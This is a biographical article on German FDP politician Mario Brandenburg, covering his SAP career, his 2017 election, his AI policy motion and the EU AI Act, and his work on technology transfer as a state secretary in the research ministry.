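# Mario Brandenburg: FDP technology politician, Bundestag member and state secretary in the German research ministry

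## Who is Mario Brandenburg, and how did he get from software into the Bundestag?

Mario Brandenburg (born 3 October 1983 in Bad Bergzabern) is a politician in Germany's economically liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP). He sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2017 to 2025. From June 2022 to November 2024 he was also Parliamentary State Secretary in the federal research ministry, a political office below cabinet rank. Before politics he worked for eight years at the software company SAP, and in parliament he specialised in technology policy, including artificial intelligence. Another FDP member of the Bundestag, Jens Brandenburg, held the same rank in the same ministry.

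Most of the dates below come from *Mario Brandenburg*, the official biography published by the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) during his time there. The end of his term as state secretary comes from a conference biography, Rise of AI's *Mario Brandenburg, Parl. State Secretary (ret)*. His exit from parliament comes from Das Parlament (2025), the Bundestag's weekly newspaper.

| Year | Step |
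| --- | --- |
| 2009 | Starts at SAP as a working student |
| 2010 | Joins the FDP |
| 2014 | Wins seats on two local councils in Rülzheim, Rhineland-Palatinate |
| 2017 | Leaves SAP, enters the Bundestag and becomes the FDP's spokesperson for technology policy |
| 2018 | Joins the Bundestag's AI study commission, an inquiry by members of parliament and outside experts |
| 2021 | Begins a second term, now as spokesperson for research, technology and innovation |
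| June 2022 | Becomes Parliamentary State Secretary |
| November 2024 | Leaves the ministry |
| 2025 | Leaves the Bundestag, having chosen not to run again |

### Business informatics and SAP

Brandenburg studied business informatics, which combines computer science with business administration. Its graduates typically build or run the systems in which companies keep their accounts, orders and staff records. He finished with a Master of Science from the University of Applied Sciences in Ludwigshafen, and also studied at the one in Karlsruhe. A German master's course normally requires a first degree, so he probably earned his in Karlsruhe. This is an inference, because neither the ministry's biography nor the one he supplied to the OECD names a university.

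SAP recruited him while he was still a student, according to *Mario Brandenburg*, an OECD profile for the organisation's network of parliamentarians. The ministry dates this to 2009 and says he started as a working student, the German term for someone who works part-time at a company while studying for a degree. He then held various positions, the last as a cloud integration architect and consultant.

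An integration architect designs the connections between a company's software systems, which programmers then build. SAP sells software that large companies use for purchasing, payroll, stock and bookkeeping. For a long time customers ran such programs on their own machines. When they began to rent some of them as cloud services, which run in a provider's data centre, they had to make the old and new systems work together. If a company enters a new employee in a rented personnel system but still runs payroll on its own machines, for example, the architect decides which system holds the authoritative record, how the fields in one correspond to those in the other, how often data moves between them, who may read it on the way, and what happens if a transfer fails halfway. The work is technical, but much of it is finding out how a customer's departments actually operate.

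The accounts of his SAP years differ slightly. The ministry mentions no sales work. Das Parlament, which interviewed him for a portrait as he was leaving parliament, described three stages: software development, consulting and international sales, but left out his title of architect. The OECD profile may reconcile the two accounts, since it says he was responsible for several markets on different continents as an integration architect. Software companies often send technical specialists to show prospective customers how a product would fit their existing systems, a job that could fairly be called either architecture or sales. This remains a guess, because none of the biographies dates the individual posts.

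The biographies do agree that he came from business software, and none of them mentions any work on artificial intelligence at SAP. His practical experience ended in 2017, and he was frank about how old it was. He told Das Parlament that when he talks to school pupils about computer science, he feels like a grandfather talking about the war, because so much has happened in ten years.

### Rülzheim and the FDP

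Brandenburg joined the FDP in 2010. Many years later, he explained the choice to Das Parlament mostly through his objections to the other parties. He found the Christian Democrats (CDU) too Christian, the Social Democrats (SPD) too collectivist, and the Greens too emotional and too inclined to tell people what to do. He dismissed the parties at both ends of the spectrum as nonsense. He also wanted society to be more open towards people who differ from the majority, which he regarded as liberal thinking.

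In 2014 voters in Rülzheim, a municipality in the south of Rhineland-Palatinate, elected him to the municipal council and to the council of the collective municipality, a tier of local government in which neighbouring municipalities share one administration. Councillors at this level serve part-time, and he kept his job at SAP. When he left the Bundestag, he planned to continue his council work, which included local matters such as parking bays.

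It was a poor time to start out in the FDP, which in 2013 had failed to enter the Bundestag for the first time in its history, according to a study of the party by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the political foundation close to the CDU. But newcomers had an advantage, because the party had no sitting members whose places it needed to protect at the next election. After its return in 2017, the FDP published a list of its 80 members, *Das sind die neuen Abgeordneten der Freien Demokraten* (2017), which marks those who had sat in the Bundestag before. Only 21 names are marked, and Brandenburg is among the other 59.

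### The election of 2017

Germans cast two votes in a federal election. The first goes to a candidate in the local constituency, and whoever has the most first votes there takes the seat. The second goes to a party, and it largely decides how many seats each party holds overall. In 2017 the path from second votes to a list seat ran roughly as follows:

1. Before the election, party delegates in each state vote on a ranked list of candidates.
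2. A party qualifies for a share of the seats if it wins at least five percent of second votes nationwide, or at least three constituencies.
3. The qualifying parties receive seats in proportion to their second votes, and each party's total is divided among its state lists.
4. From a state's allotment the officials subtract the constituencies that the party has won there. The remaining seats go to the names on the list, from the top down.

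Brandenburg stood both in the constituency of Südpfalz and on the state list, as was standard in his party. All 15 FDP constituency candidates in Rhineland-Palatinate were also among the 40 names on its list, according to the state returning officer's overview of the candidates, *Zugelassene Wahlvorschläge* (Landeswahlleiter Rheinland-Pfalz, 2017).

Brandenburg was third on the FDP's list in Rhineland-Palatinate. The party won four seats in the state, all from the list (Landeswahlleiter Rheinland-Pfalz, *Die Wahl zum 19. Deutschen Bundestag am 24. September 2017*, 2017). The other three went to Manuel Höferlin and Sandra Weeser, who were ahead of him, and Carina Konrad, who was behind him. The FDP won no constituency anywhere in Germany, so all 80 of its members entered the Bundestag from party lists.

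He came fifth in Südpfalz itself. The table combines provisional results from the returning officer's companion volume on the constituencies, also titled *Die Wahl zum 19. Deutschen Bundestag am 24. September 2017* (2017), with the candidates' names published by the Stadt Landau in der Pfalz (2017), the largest town in the area.

| Candidate | Party | First votes | Share | Entered the Bundestag |
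| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas Gebhart | CDU | 68,583 | 40.3% | by constituency |
| Thomas Hitschler | SPD | 44,223 | 26.0% | by list |
| Heiko Wildberg | AfD (right-wing populist) | 20,929 | 12.3% | by list |
| Tobias Lindner | Greens | 13,500 | 7.9% | by list |
| Mario Brandenburg | FDP | 10,200 | 6.0% | by list |
| Simon Georg Bludovsky | The Left | 8,016 | 4.7% | no |
| Bernd Ließfeld | Free Voters | 4,548 | 2.7% | no |

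Five of the seven candidates entered parliament, four of them after losing the constituency race. Such a defeat carries little stigma in Germany, and list members commonly look after the area where they stood. Brandenburg's OECD profile describes him as representing "his constituency", although he legally held his seat through the state list.

The results show no sign that Brandenburg had a personal following. In Südpfalz the FDP took 17,559 second votes, or 10.3 percent, while he took 6.0 percent of first votes. Some gap is normal, since supporters of small parties often give their first vote to a candidate with a chance of winning. But he was also below the 6.9 percent average for FDP candidates across the state, even though the party's second-vote share in Südpfalz almost matched its state average. In Landau he had 5.5 percent and fell to sixth, behind The Left.

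Brandenburg entered the Bundestag thanks to the FDP's recovery. The party's second-vote share in Rhineland-Palatinate rose from 5.5 percent in 2013 to 10.4 percent in 2017, according to the final figures in *Bundestagswahl 2017* (2017), published in the state statistical office's monthly, Statistische Monatshefte Rheinland-Pfalz. He was third on the FDP's state list and might have won a seat with a weaker result. The Left won three seats in the state with 6.8 percent, which suggests that a similar share would have been enough for him, provided the FDP cleared the threshold nationally.

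Brandenburg later told Das Parlament that he got into the Bundestag "rather by chance". That fairly describes his intentions, and he did depend on a national swing that he could do little about. But he must also have sought his third place on the list of 40 and won over the party's delegates to get it.

### Aims on arrival

A month after the election, a liberal party website interviewed him for a series on the twelve new members who belonged to the Young Liberals, the FDP's youth organisation. *Mario Brandenburg ist ein Experte im Politikfeld Digitalisierung* (2017) introduced him with the party's slogan "Digitalisierung first, Bedenken second" ("digitalisation first, misgivings second") and presented his job in software as proof that he knew the subject.

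Brandenburg said he had never planned to go into politics and so had no political role models. He had joined the local council on his own initiative because he wanted to do something for his municipality. Asked what he had learned in his first week in Berlin, he said that at 34 he had been forced to start using a fax machine.

His main aim was to drive out "German Angst" about digitalisation. Germans use the English phrase for what they see as a national habit of worrying about anything new. He said getting rid of it would be a start. He also wanted to rekindle enthusiasm for Europe, allow the controlled sale of cannabis to adults, and address fairness between generations, above all in pensions. The introduction also lists support for company founders.

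These are attitudes more than policies. He named no digital law he wanted to change and no sum he wanted to spend, and artificial intelligence did not come up. A short promotional interview leaves little room for a programme, and the party chose the questions. He made the same point again in 2025, telling Das Parlament that people in Germany were too inclined to be fearful. He added that everything to do with innovation and technology was a European matter.

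### The offices he went on to hold

The Bundestag does most of its work through parliamentary groups (Fraktionen). A group consists of Bundestag members from one party or from allied parties, and needs at least five percent of the chamber's members. Groups can introduce bills and motions and put formal written questions to the government. A group's size determines its speaking time and share of committee seats. The FDP group of 2017 had 80 of the 709 members. It sat in opposition until 2021, when the party joined the SPD and the Greens in government.

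In his first term, Brandenburg sat on two Bundestag committees, one for education, research and technology assessment and the other for the digital agenda. Each committee examines bills in its policy field line by line before the whole house votes.

A spokesperson leads a parliamentary group's work on one policy field. The job includes drafting the group's motions on the subject, speaking on them in the chamber and answering the press. Colleagues who work on other subjects usually follow the spokesperson's advice on how to vote. In opposition, the post brings visibility and influence inside the party but little power over legislation, because the governing majority normally votes down the opposition's motions.

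A Parliamentary State Secretary is a member of the Bundestag who assists a federal minister and stands in for the minister in debates, committees and public appearances, while keeping the parliamentary seat. Career officials, who also hold the title of state secretary, run the ministry's administration. When the minister leaves office, the Parliamentary State Secretary does too.

The research ministry had two such posts, held from June 2022 by Mario Brandenburg and Jens Brandenburg. Jens took office first, in December 2021, according to AHK Griechenland's *Dr. Jens Brandenburg*, a short biography from the German-Greek chamber of commerce. Some accounts also give 2021 for Mario, possibly because they confuse him with Jens. Jens has a doctorate from the University of Mannheim, where he studied political science, and worked for a management consultancy before entering parliament, according to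 BMBF's *Dr. Jens Brandenburg*. He entered the Bundestag in the same year as Mario, but from the list in neighbouring Baden-Württemberg. Bundestag records put the constituency after the surname, so Mario appears as "Brandenburg (Südpfalz)" and Jens as "Brandenburg (Rhein-Neckar)".

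## What did he argue for on AI as the FDP's technology spokesperson?

Brandenburg wanted Germany to adopt AI faster and fear it less. He also put his name to the view that lawmakers should regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. The fullest statement of this position is an FDP motion from April 2021, on which he is the first signatory. However, the motion came from the whole parliamentary group, and when the Bundestag first debated it, he spoke almost entirely about microchips.

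During his time as spokesperson, a speaker biography from the Rise of AI conference described him as "a true believer in the power of technology". AI was only part of the job, which from 2021 also covered research and innovation. The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/192* records a motion on genetic engineering that he led after the success of the vaccine maker BioNTech. In June 2021 Houben, Brandenburg and colleagues submitted a written question to the government, *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz bei der Beantwortung von Kleinen Anfragen*, about using AI to answer such questions from members of parliament.

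### The AI study commission

The Bundestag sets up a study commission (Enquete-Kommission) to examine a large subject before it legislates. Such a commission can recommend laws but not pass them. The AI commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. They met 94 times, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), a trade unionist and an SPD politician who served on it and later compiled excerpts from its report.

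Much of the work took place in six project groups: economy; the state; health; work, education and research; mobility; and media. The final report, printed paper 19/23700, came out on 28 October 2020 and is about 800 pages long. It includes 71 separate opinions in which members recorded their dissent.

The commission considered only "weak" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks that were already in use or realistic within a few years. Its members wrote that no existing system came close to human abilities, and they thought it very unlikely that one soon would. They advised against treating all AI with suspicion. They recommended that lawmakers impose requirements only on high-risk uses and demand more transparency where a system's failure would matter more.

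The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists Brandenburg as a deputy member of the project groups on the economy and on media. The FDP had one full member and one deputy in each project group, and the full member in both of Brandenburg's groups was Aljoscha Burchardt, an outside expert. The economy group discussed places to try out ideas quickly and shared data spaces for companies, according to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019). Both ideas appear again in the 2021 motion.

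Although he held deputy seats, he was the FDP's main speaker on the commission's work. When the commission presented its results on 28 September 2020, he was scheduled to sum up for the FDP in a 15-minute slot shared with the CDU/CSU and The Left, according to the Bundestag programme. In the plenary debate on 5 November, he spoke before the other FDP speaker, Daniela Kluckert, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020).

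The research committee discussed the report on 18 November. According to the minutes in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), the FDP was pleased that every parliamentary group now had someone who had seriously studied AI, but complained that the word "risk" appeared twice as often as "opportunity". It argued that politicians should relieve people's partly justified fears by writing down solutions. The minutes list remarks by group rather than by speaker, but Brandenburg may well have been the speaker because he was the FDP's rapporteur, the member who handles an item for the group.

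The word count is weak evidence that the report is gloomy, because a commission that recommends rules for "high-risk uses" will write "risk" often even if it aims to exempt all other uses. The FDP's other complaint is stronger. After two years, the commission had produced a PDF that machines could not read, with no website or dashboard, which was of little use to start-ups.

### The motion of April 2021

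Earlier in the term, Brandenburg had led a motion calling on the government to direct its AI strategy towards results. His second AI motion, on 13 April 2021, was much broader. *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (Brandenburg, Suding and colleagues, 2021) put 18 demands to the federal government. The title means roughly "ensuring that people can think for themselves about technology", as *Mündigkeit* is the condition of an adult who can judge and decide independently.

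| Subject | Demands | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | 2, 3, 4 | Data skills in schools, training and universities; modern equipment for schools; public information campaigns |
| Transparency | 5 | A "digital package leaflet" for AI systems |
| Data and competition | 6, 8, 9, 14, 16 | Voluntary data sharing, more uniform data protection, open government data, conduct rules for dominant platforms |
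| Technology transfer | 7, 10, 11, 12, 13 | Venture capital, support for small firms, regulatory sandboxes, European research networks |
| Regulation | 17 | No ex-ante regulation; existing certification standards first |
| The state's own work | 1, 15, 18 | A faster AI strategy, AI in public administration, better networks |

The education demands are the most ambitious. The signatories wanted secondary schools to have robotics rooms, 3D printers and materials for genetic engineering. For adults, they cited the Finnish online course "Elements of AI" as a model. They also hoped that information campaigns would make people more accepting of technology. That hope is in tension with the paper's title, since people who can judge for themselves may also decide against a product.

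For small firms, the FDP proposed advice centres, AI trainers and regional clusters. It suggested that Germany specialise in niches such as "small data" (methods that learn from few examples). Researchers would get better access to data through a graduated, voluntary release that people could withdraw. The Left pointed out in the November committee session that the study commission had agreed on this model for health data. The motion does not give an overall cost.

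### A diagnosis system under the motion

The motion's most distinctive proposals are the leaflet and the sandbox. A hypothetical program that checks chest X-rays for lung cancer shows how they would work.

Under the fifth demand, the leaflet would list the categories of data the program takes in and puts out. The inputs might be the image, the patient's age and sex, and whether she smokes, and the outputs might be a probability of cancer and a mark on the suspicious area. The program's exact workings would remain a trade secret. The patient could also use her existing rights under EU data protection law to ask for the data held about her. The signatories believed this would be enough for her to understand and assess the result.

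It probably would not be. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 patients have cancer, and the program detects 9 of them but raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the 990 healthy patients. It flags 108 people in total, so a patient with a positive result has about an 8 percent chance of having cancer. She cannot work this out from a list of data categories. She needs the error rates, ideally for people like her. The maker could publish those without revealing how the program works, so protecting trade secrets does not explain why the leaflet leaves them out.

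The eleventh demand is for a sandbox, where researchers can test a technology in real conditions under lighter rules. The signatories named a hospital and a motorway as possible sites. A hospital might run the X-ray program while its radiologists continued to read every image. Researchers would count what the program and the radiologists each missed, and other hospitals could learn from the results. The motion does not specify which rules the hospital could drop, who would supervise it, or who would compensate a patient who was harmed.

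EU rules on medical devices, which can cover software, already require makers to show that their products are safe before selling them. The FDP wanted certification to start from the standards for products without AI, which would leave the X-ray program under ex-ante rules. The party therefore seems to have opposed an extra layer of such rules for AI.

### Is AI a "risk technology"?

In the seventeenth demand, the signatories say that AI "is not a risk technology" and warn against confusing risky fields with risky technologies. Similar image recognition can sort holiday photos or look for tumours, for example, but an error is trivial in the first case and possibly fatal in the second. A law that covered the technique itself would burden photo sorting with rules meant for medical use.

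Others agreed with much of this. The study commission had recommended limiting only high-risk uses, and in the April debate Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD also called for a risk-based approach. But she wanted strict checks before use, and criticised a leaked EU draft for letting many makers of high-risk systems assess their own products. The main dispute was over whether makers should have to pass checks before selling a system or be held responsible for it afterwards.

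The motion is inconsistent on ex-ante regulation. The same demand that rejects it also calls on the government to set requirements for how systems work in risky fields. A maker would presumably have to meet those requirements before putting a system to use.

The demand to close gaps in liability "where necessary" fits the argument better. Liability applies after harm, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful. Liability works less well when the injured person has to prove a fault inside a system she cannot examine, and the leaflet would not help her much with that.

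The signatories also insisted that a human must make the final decision, but they put this in the demand about information campaigns and attached no legal mechanism to it. Someone still has to ensure in advance that the doctor has the time, information and authority to overrule the program. The study commission had recognized this difficulty when discussing public offices. It reasoned that the more often officials simply follow an AI recommendation, the more the recommendation itself affects the citizen, and the stronger the case for a law governing its use.

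General-purpose models, which developers train on very broad data and other companies build into many different products, pose a harder problem for the argument. A model that is good at finding security flaws in software can help a defender or an attacker, and it has that ability before anyone has chosen a field of use. The developer can test for it, but a hospital regulator or a firm that only wants a customer service assistant cannot sensibly do so. Once a developer has published a model for download, no authority can recall every copy.

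A defender of the motion could reply that harm still requires a person who misuses the model, that criminal law covers such people, and that rules for the model would burden all its harmless uses. The defender could add that only the most capable models raise this concern, while "AI" includes a vast number of modest programs. These arguments are largely enough to defend the claim that AI in general is not a risk technology, but not the rejection of ex-ante rules, because liability and criminal law come too late when the damage is very large or the culprit cannot pay for it.

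The FDP was not alone in overlooking this in 2021. The study commission had set aside anything beyond weak AI, and the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

### What became of the motion

The Bundestag debated the motion on 16 April 2021 together with the government's updated AI strategy, its microelectronics programme and two AfD motions. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2021), René Röspel of the SPD said that some of the FDP's ideas were worth examining, but the party's demand for better-equipped schools annoyed him. He complained that in North Rhine-Westphalia, where the FDP was then part of the government, families did not know on Friday evening how school would look on Monday.

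On 5 May the research committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion, as did the committees for the economy and the digital agenda. In all three, every other parliamentary group voted against the FDP. The research committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), gives some of the reasons. The SPD thought that existing programmes already met several of the demands. The Greens felt that the motion lacked a European initiative and were surprised that the FDP, of all parties, wanted extra regulation of its own. They presumably meant the demands for new rules on transparency and data, although the motion also argued against over-regulation. The government also preferred a European law to a national one.

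In its own contribution that day, the FDP criticised the government's AI strategy, in which it had counted 23 sentences beginning "We want". It noted that Germans still carried yellow paper vaccination records, although the economy minister had promised that the country would lead in digital government by 2021. The FDP praised the strategy's European elements and the increase in funding from three to five billion euros, but complained that the money was flowing out too slowly. The Greens put the amount at 137 million euros in 2020. Brandenburg was again the rapporteur, and the word counting suggests that the FDP's speaker was the same as in November.

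### The motion and the EU AI Act

The European Commission published its proposals on 21 April 2021, eight days after the date of the motion, along with a policy paper, *Förderung eines europäischen Konzepts für künstliche Intelligenz* (2021). The resulting AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

| Question | FDP motion (2021) | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
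| Duties before market entry | No ex-ante regulation; start from existing certification standards | Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system and assess its conformity with the law |
| General-purpose models | No mention | Separate duties for developers, with stricter ones for the most capable models |
| Explanation | Leaflet on categories of data | Instructions for the organisations that use high-risk systems; a right to an explanation of certain decisions |
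| Human control | A human makes the final decision | Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
| Sandboxes | Test sites such as a hospital or a motorway | At least one in every member state |

Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for, which was also the FDP's starting point. The EU also adopted sandboxes, and it went further than the motion by making the principle of human control a design requirement. But it created ex-ante rules for high-risk uses, contrary to the FDP's central demand. It also regulated general-purpose models regardless of their field of use, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules against developers since August 2026.

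German implementation has been slow enough to become a political issue. In June 2026, a Bundestag committee reported on a Green motion to speed it up (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026).

### His own words

Brandenburg's speech of 16 April 2021 focused on the risk that Germany would depend on others for the chips on which AI runs. "Without hardware, no software," he told the chamber. If Europe failed at hardware, he argued, it might as well stop drawing up AI strategies. He did not discuss the leaflet, the sandboxes or ex-ante regulation, and he said nothing about the dangers of AI.

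He compared the government's microelectronics programme, worth 400 million euros over four years, with the 28 billion that South Korea's leading companies planned to invest in the following year alone. He added that Europe's share of the market for chipmaking equipment had fallen from 10 percent to under 5 percent. That figure is doubtful, because the Dutch company ASML is one of the world's largest suppliers of such equipment. He may have meant another part of the chip industry. He also attacked the government and the EU for quietly accepting the sale of the chip designer Arm to Nvidia, because he valued Arm as a neutral European supplier. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022 after regulators objected.

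Brandenburg proposed attracting foreign manufacturers to Germany and improving conditions for investors. He argued that the state should stop trying to build everything itself because it had neither the money nor the competence to keep up. But he also called 100 million euros a year a drop in the ocean and asked for a joint European effort. The two demands are compatible if public money goes into attracting private factories, but he did not say how much that would take.

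The available texts on military AI are all by others. The FDP-Fraktion (2018) warned of an arms race between American companies and state-funded research in China, and noted that armies and intelligence services could use AI too. It concluded that the countries leading the research would also set the ethical framework. Schröder judged that the study commission's report agreed with his union's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons. Brandenburg belonged to both the parliamentary group and the commission, but neither text establishes his personal view.

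### The coalition talks of 2021

After the September 2021 election, the FDP negotiated a coalition with the SPD and the Greens. Brandenburg joined the FDP's delegation in the working group on digital innovation and infrastructure. Jens Zimmermann (SPD), Malte Spitz (Greens) and Andreas Pinkwart (FDP) led the group.

In their agreement that November, the three parties supported the European AI Act and a risk-based approach. They promised rules on liability and said they would avoid ex-ante regulation that holds back innovation. The pledge on ex-ante regulation is close to the seventeenth demand of the April motion, though a working group wrote it collectively and it is not known who proposed the wording. The SPD and the Greens had accepted a softer version of what they had voted down in committee six months earlier. The parties also wanted EU law to ban biometric recognition in public spaces,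 a cause Korkmaz-Emre had championed in the April debate.

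## What did he do in the research ministry, and how did his time in office end?

Brandenburg's main responsibility in the ministry was technology transfer, turning research results into products, companies or public services. He lost the office in November 2024, when the governing coalition collapsed and his minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger (FDP), had to leave office. He kept his Bundestag seat until March 2025, having announced months before the coalition collapsed that he would not run again.

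### Taking over from Thomas Sattelberger

Brandenburg succeeded Thomas Sattelberger, a former head of personnel at Deutsche Telekom who had become Parliamentary State Secretary in December 2021. In May 2022, Sattelberger asked to leave for health and personal reasons. The BMBF dates Brandenburg's appointment to June 2022, while Rise of AI gives July. Accounts that date it to 2021 are wrong, because Sattelberger held the post then.

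Sattelberger had also been the ministry's commissioner for transfer and spin-offs since January 2022. A spin-off is a company that researchers found to sell something they developed at a university or institute. For example, a physicist who wants to sell a sensor that finds leaks in hydrogen pipes needs money for a prototype that a manufacturer would take seriously, time away from teaching, and the right to use the patent, which her university may own. A federal commissioner can press for better conditions in all three areas but cannot order German universities to grant them, because they answer mainly to the states.

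Sattelberger gave up the state secretary post but remained commissioner for another two months. Brandenburg therefore took office without the commissioner's role, which later became his main responsibility.

| Period | Parliamentary State Secretary | Transfer commissioner | Terms for the commissioner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to May 2022 | Sattelberger | Sattelberger | Part of the state office, no extra pay |
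| June and July 2022 | Brandenburg | Sattelberger | Freelance contract, unpaid, with 2,000 euros a month for expenses |
| From 1 August 2022 | Brandenburg | Brandenburg | Part of the state office, no extra pay |

The CDU/CSU, the largest opposition group, wanted to know who had been in charge and submitted 15 questions, dated 22 August, under the title *Arbeit des Beauftragten für Transfer und Ausgründungen aus der Wissenschaft* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2022). The government replied on 20 September in Bundestag printed paper 20/3563.

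According to the reply, Judith Pirscher, a career state secretary, ran the ministry's administration and normally had the final say on it. Brandenburg supported the minister in government business. Sattelberger publicly presented the ministry's views on transfer, coordinated the main activities and kept up contacts with researchers, companies and parliament. Sattelberger therefore spoke for the ministry on transfer for two months, although he had resigned from its leadership and Brandenburg had already succeeded him.

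Officials in the ministry draft submissions, which their superiors sign in turn before they go to the minister. The CDU/CSU suspected that the commissioner now saw each paper twice, once to comment and once in place of a state secretary. The government said he saw it only once, but added that papers meant for the career state secretary also went to the commissioner for comment after the head of department had signed them. Once Brandenburg held both posts, he could therefore comment on transfer matters before either Pirscher or the minister decided them, which gave him some influence but no power to decide.

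The government avoided the question in two of its replies. When asked whether Sattelberger's contract set targets, and bonuses for reaching them, it said only that it had agreed no bonuses. When asked how many hours a week a Parliamentary State Secretary works, it said the workload varied too much to give a figure. The missing answer on targets matters more, because without targets it is hard to judge whether a commissioner has succeeded. Brandenburg had no contract, so he had no contractual targets.

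The dispute was part of a wider attack on the ministry. On 1 September 2022 Der Spiegel reported the CDU/CSU's complaint that research policy was getting too little priority, under the headline "An der Spitze planlos" (roughly, "no plan at the top"). In a separate parliamentary question to the government, the group listed broken funding promises, programmes that had stopped without warning, and cuts at two bodies that fund international academic exchange. As an opposition party it had an incentive to criticise the ministry, but it could also point to a newspaper report of sharp criticism from researchers. Most of these complaints were about money, for which the minister was responsible, and Brandenburg had been in office for only about three months.

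### The agency that was to help smaller universities

The largest transfer project was the German Agency for Transfer and Innovation (DATI). The 2021 coalition agreement had promised to found it, according to a CDU/CSU question titled *Deutsche Agentur für Transfer und Innovation* (Deutscher Bundestag). It was to support technological and social innovations, above all at universities of applied sciences and at small and medium-sized universities, working with start-ups, smaller companies and public bodies. Universities of applied sciences, where Brandenburg himself had studied, train people for practical professions. Their professors usually teach more than those at other universities and have fewer research staff, so good ideas there can easily go undeveloped.

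Brandenburg inherited a plan that had already drawn criticism. On 20 July 2022, twelve days before he became commissioner, the Startup-Verband (2022), the German start-up association, objected that the ministry's outline did not provide for more spin-offs from research, despite the agency's name. The association represents founders and naturally wanted the agency to serve them, but its criticism raised a real choice between two kinds of transfer. A local firm that improves a product with help from a nearby university needs different support from a new company that attracts venture capital, and the coalition agreement leaned towards the first.

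By February 2023 the CDU/CSU was asking when the ministry would present a worked-out concept. In the same list of questions (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023), it also asked what criteria the government used to distinguish small, medium-sized and large universities. The criteria mattered because an agency that favours small and medium-sized universities needs a rule for deciding who may apply.

It is hard to tell how much Brandenburg shaped DATI. According to the government's 2022 reply, Sattelberger, as commissioner, could comment on the plans for the agency. Brandenburg took over that role and so had a formal say in the agency's design for more than two years, but the reply does not show which features he proposed or opposed.

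In 2025 the next governing coalition, made up of CDU, CSU and SPD, agreed to set up a different body, the German applied research community (DAFG), according to the Bundesregierung (2026). At a public hearing in December 2025, experts on transfer, spin-offs and universities of applied sciences disagreed about its form but all wanted quick progress, because preparatory work and pilot projects already existed. The plans suggest that DATI had not become the permanent institution the earlier coalition had promised.

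### SPRIND and the seats that came with the office

Brandenburg also joined the supervisory board of SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, in 2022. SPRIND finances ideas that could create new markets or overturn existing ones, so it takes on projects with a high risk of failure. A supervisory board oversees the management and does not normally run individual projects. Sattelberger had sat on the same board because of his office, so the seat very probably passed to Brandenburg with the job.

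Brandenburg held two further seats ex officio, one in the senate of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organisation for applied research, and one on the board of the German Foundation for Peace Research. The Fraunhofer seat suited his brief, but the foundation seat does not indicate any special interest in peace research.

### The AI action plan of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after Brandenburg took office. The ministry's main response was its AI action plan, the *BMBF-Aktionsplan Künstliche Intelligenz*. Stark-Watzinger signed the foreword. The plan has a chapter on application and transfer, which was Brandenburg's field, but that alone does not show that he helped write it.

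The BMBF presented the plan as an update of its contribution to the 2018 federal AI strategy. The ministry was already running 50 AI measures and promised at least 20 more, in eleven fields of action. These fields covered research, computing power and skills, as well as uses in health, education and business, and cooperation within Europe. The minister wanted Germany to be among the leaders in robotics, health, education and AI start-ups. The research targets included producing more AI publications than Britain and making clear progress towards explainable and trustworthy AI systems.

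The ministry also wanted to treat access to AI tools as a basic public service, much like fast internet. It planned to start testing generative AI on its own work by the end of 2023.

The headline figure for AI funding was more than 1.6 billion euros over the parliamentary term. The ministry's annual figures show how much of this money was new.

| Year | AI budget (million euros) | Change on the year before |
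| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 17.4 | |
| 2018 | 20.5 | +18% |
| 2019 | 41.9 | +104% |
| 2020 | 85.7 | +105% |
| 2021 | 120.2 | +40% |
| 2022 | 280.4 | +133% |
| 2023 (planned) | 427.2 | +52% |
| 2024 (planned) | 483.3 | +13% |

The budget for 2023 was more than twenty times that of 2017, but the steepest rise of the term came before the plan, and the 1.6 billion includes money that the ministry had spent in 2022. The budgets for 2022 to 2024 add up to about 1.19 billion, which left roughly 410 million still to come, most of it presumably in 2025. The coalition collapsed in a dispute over the federal budget before 2025 began.

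The companies that were supposed to benefit liked the aims but doubted they would be carried out. On 23 August 2023, the KI Bundesverband (2023), an association of nearly 400 German AI companies, particularly welcomed the promise of more computing power, which German companies need to train large models, and called for the money to follow soon. The version the ministry later published mentions meetings in October, so the association was responding to an earlier text.

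Its main argument was that Germany had plenty of good strategy papers but too little implementation. By May 2023 the federal government had spent 1.28 billion of the five billion euros set aside for its AI strategy. The FDP had made the same complaint in opposition in 2021, and it now applied to a government in which the party held both the finance and research ministries. The association also criticised cuts to AI spending in the 2024 draft budget. The research ministry's figures were rising, but the association was counting all ministries together. It wanted the government to fund a few large projects instead of many small ones, and a plan with 70 measures was open to that criticism.

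### How the ministry viewed the risks

Stark-Watzinger wrote in the foreword that regulation or bans alone would not help. The ministry argued that a country that sees AI mainly as a risk misses its benefits and loses the ability to shape the technology in its own interest. It also warned against letting extreme or doomsday scenarios guide the debate. Much of this resembles the motion that Brandenburg had led in 2021, though these views were widely shared in the FDP.

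The ministry welcomed the risk-based approach of the draft EU AI Act, on condition that the law did not hold back innovation. It reasoned that requiring more transparency or robustness than engineers could yet achieve would amount to a ban, and that too much paperwork could have a similar effect. It therefore wanted to fund research into ways of meeting the requirements.

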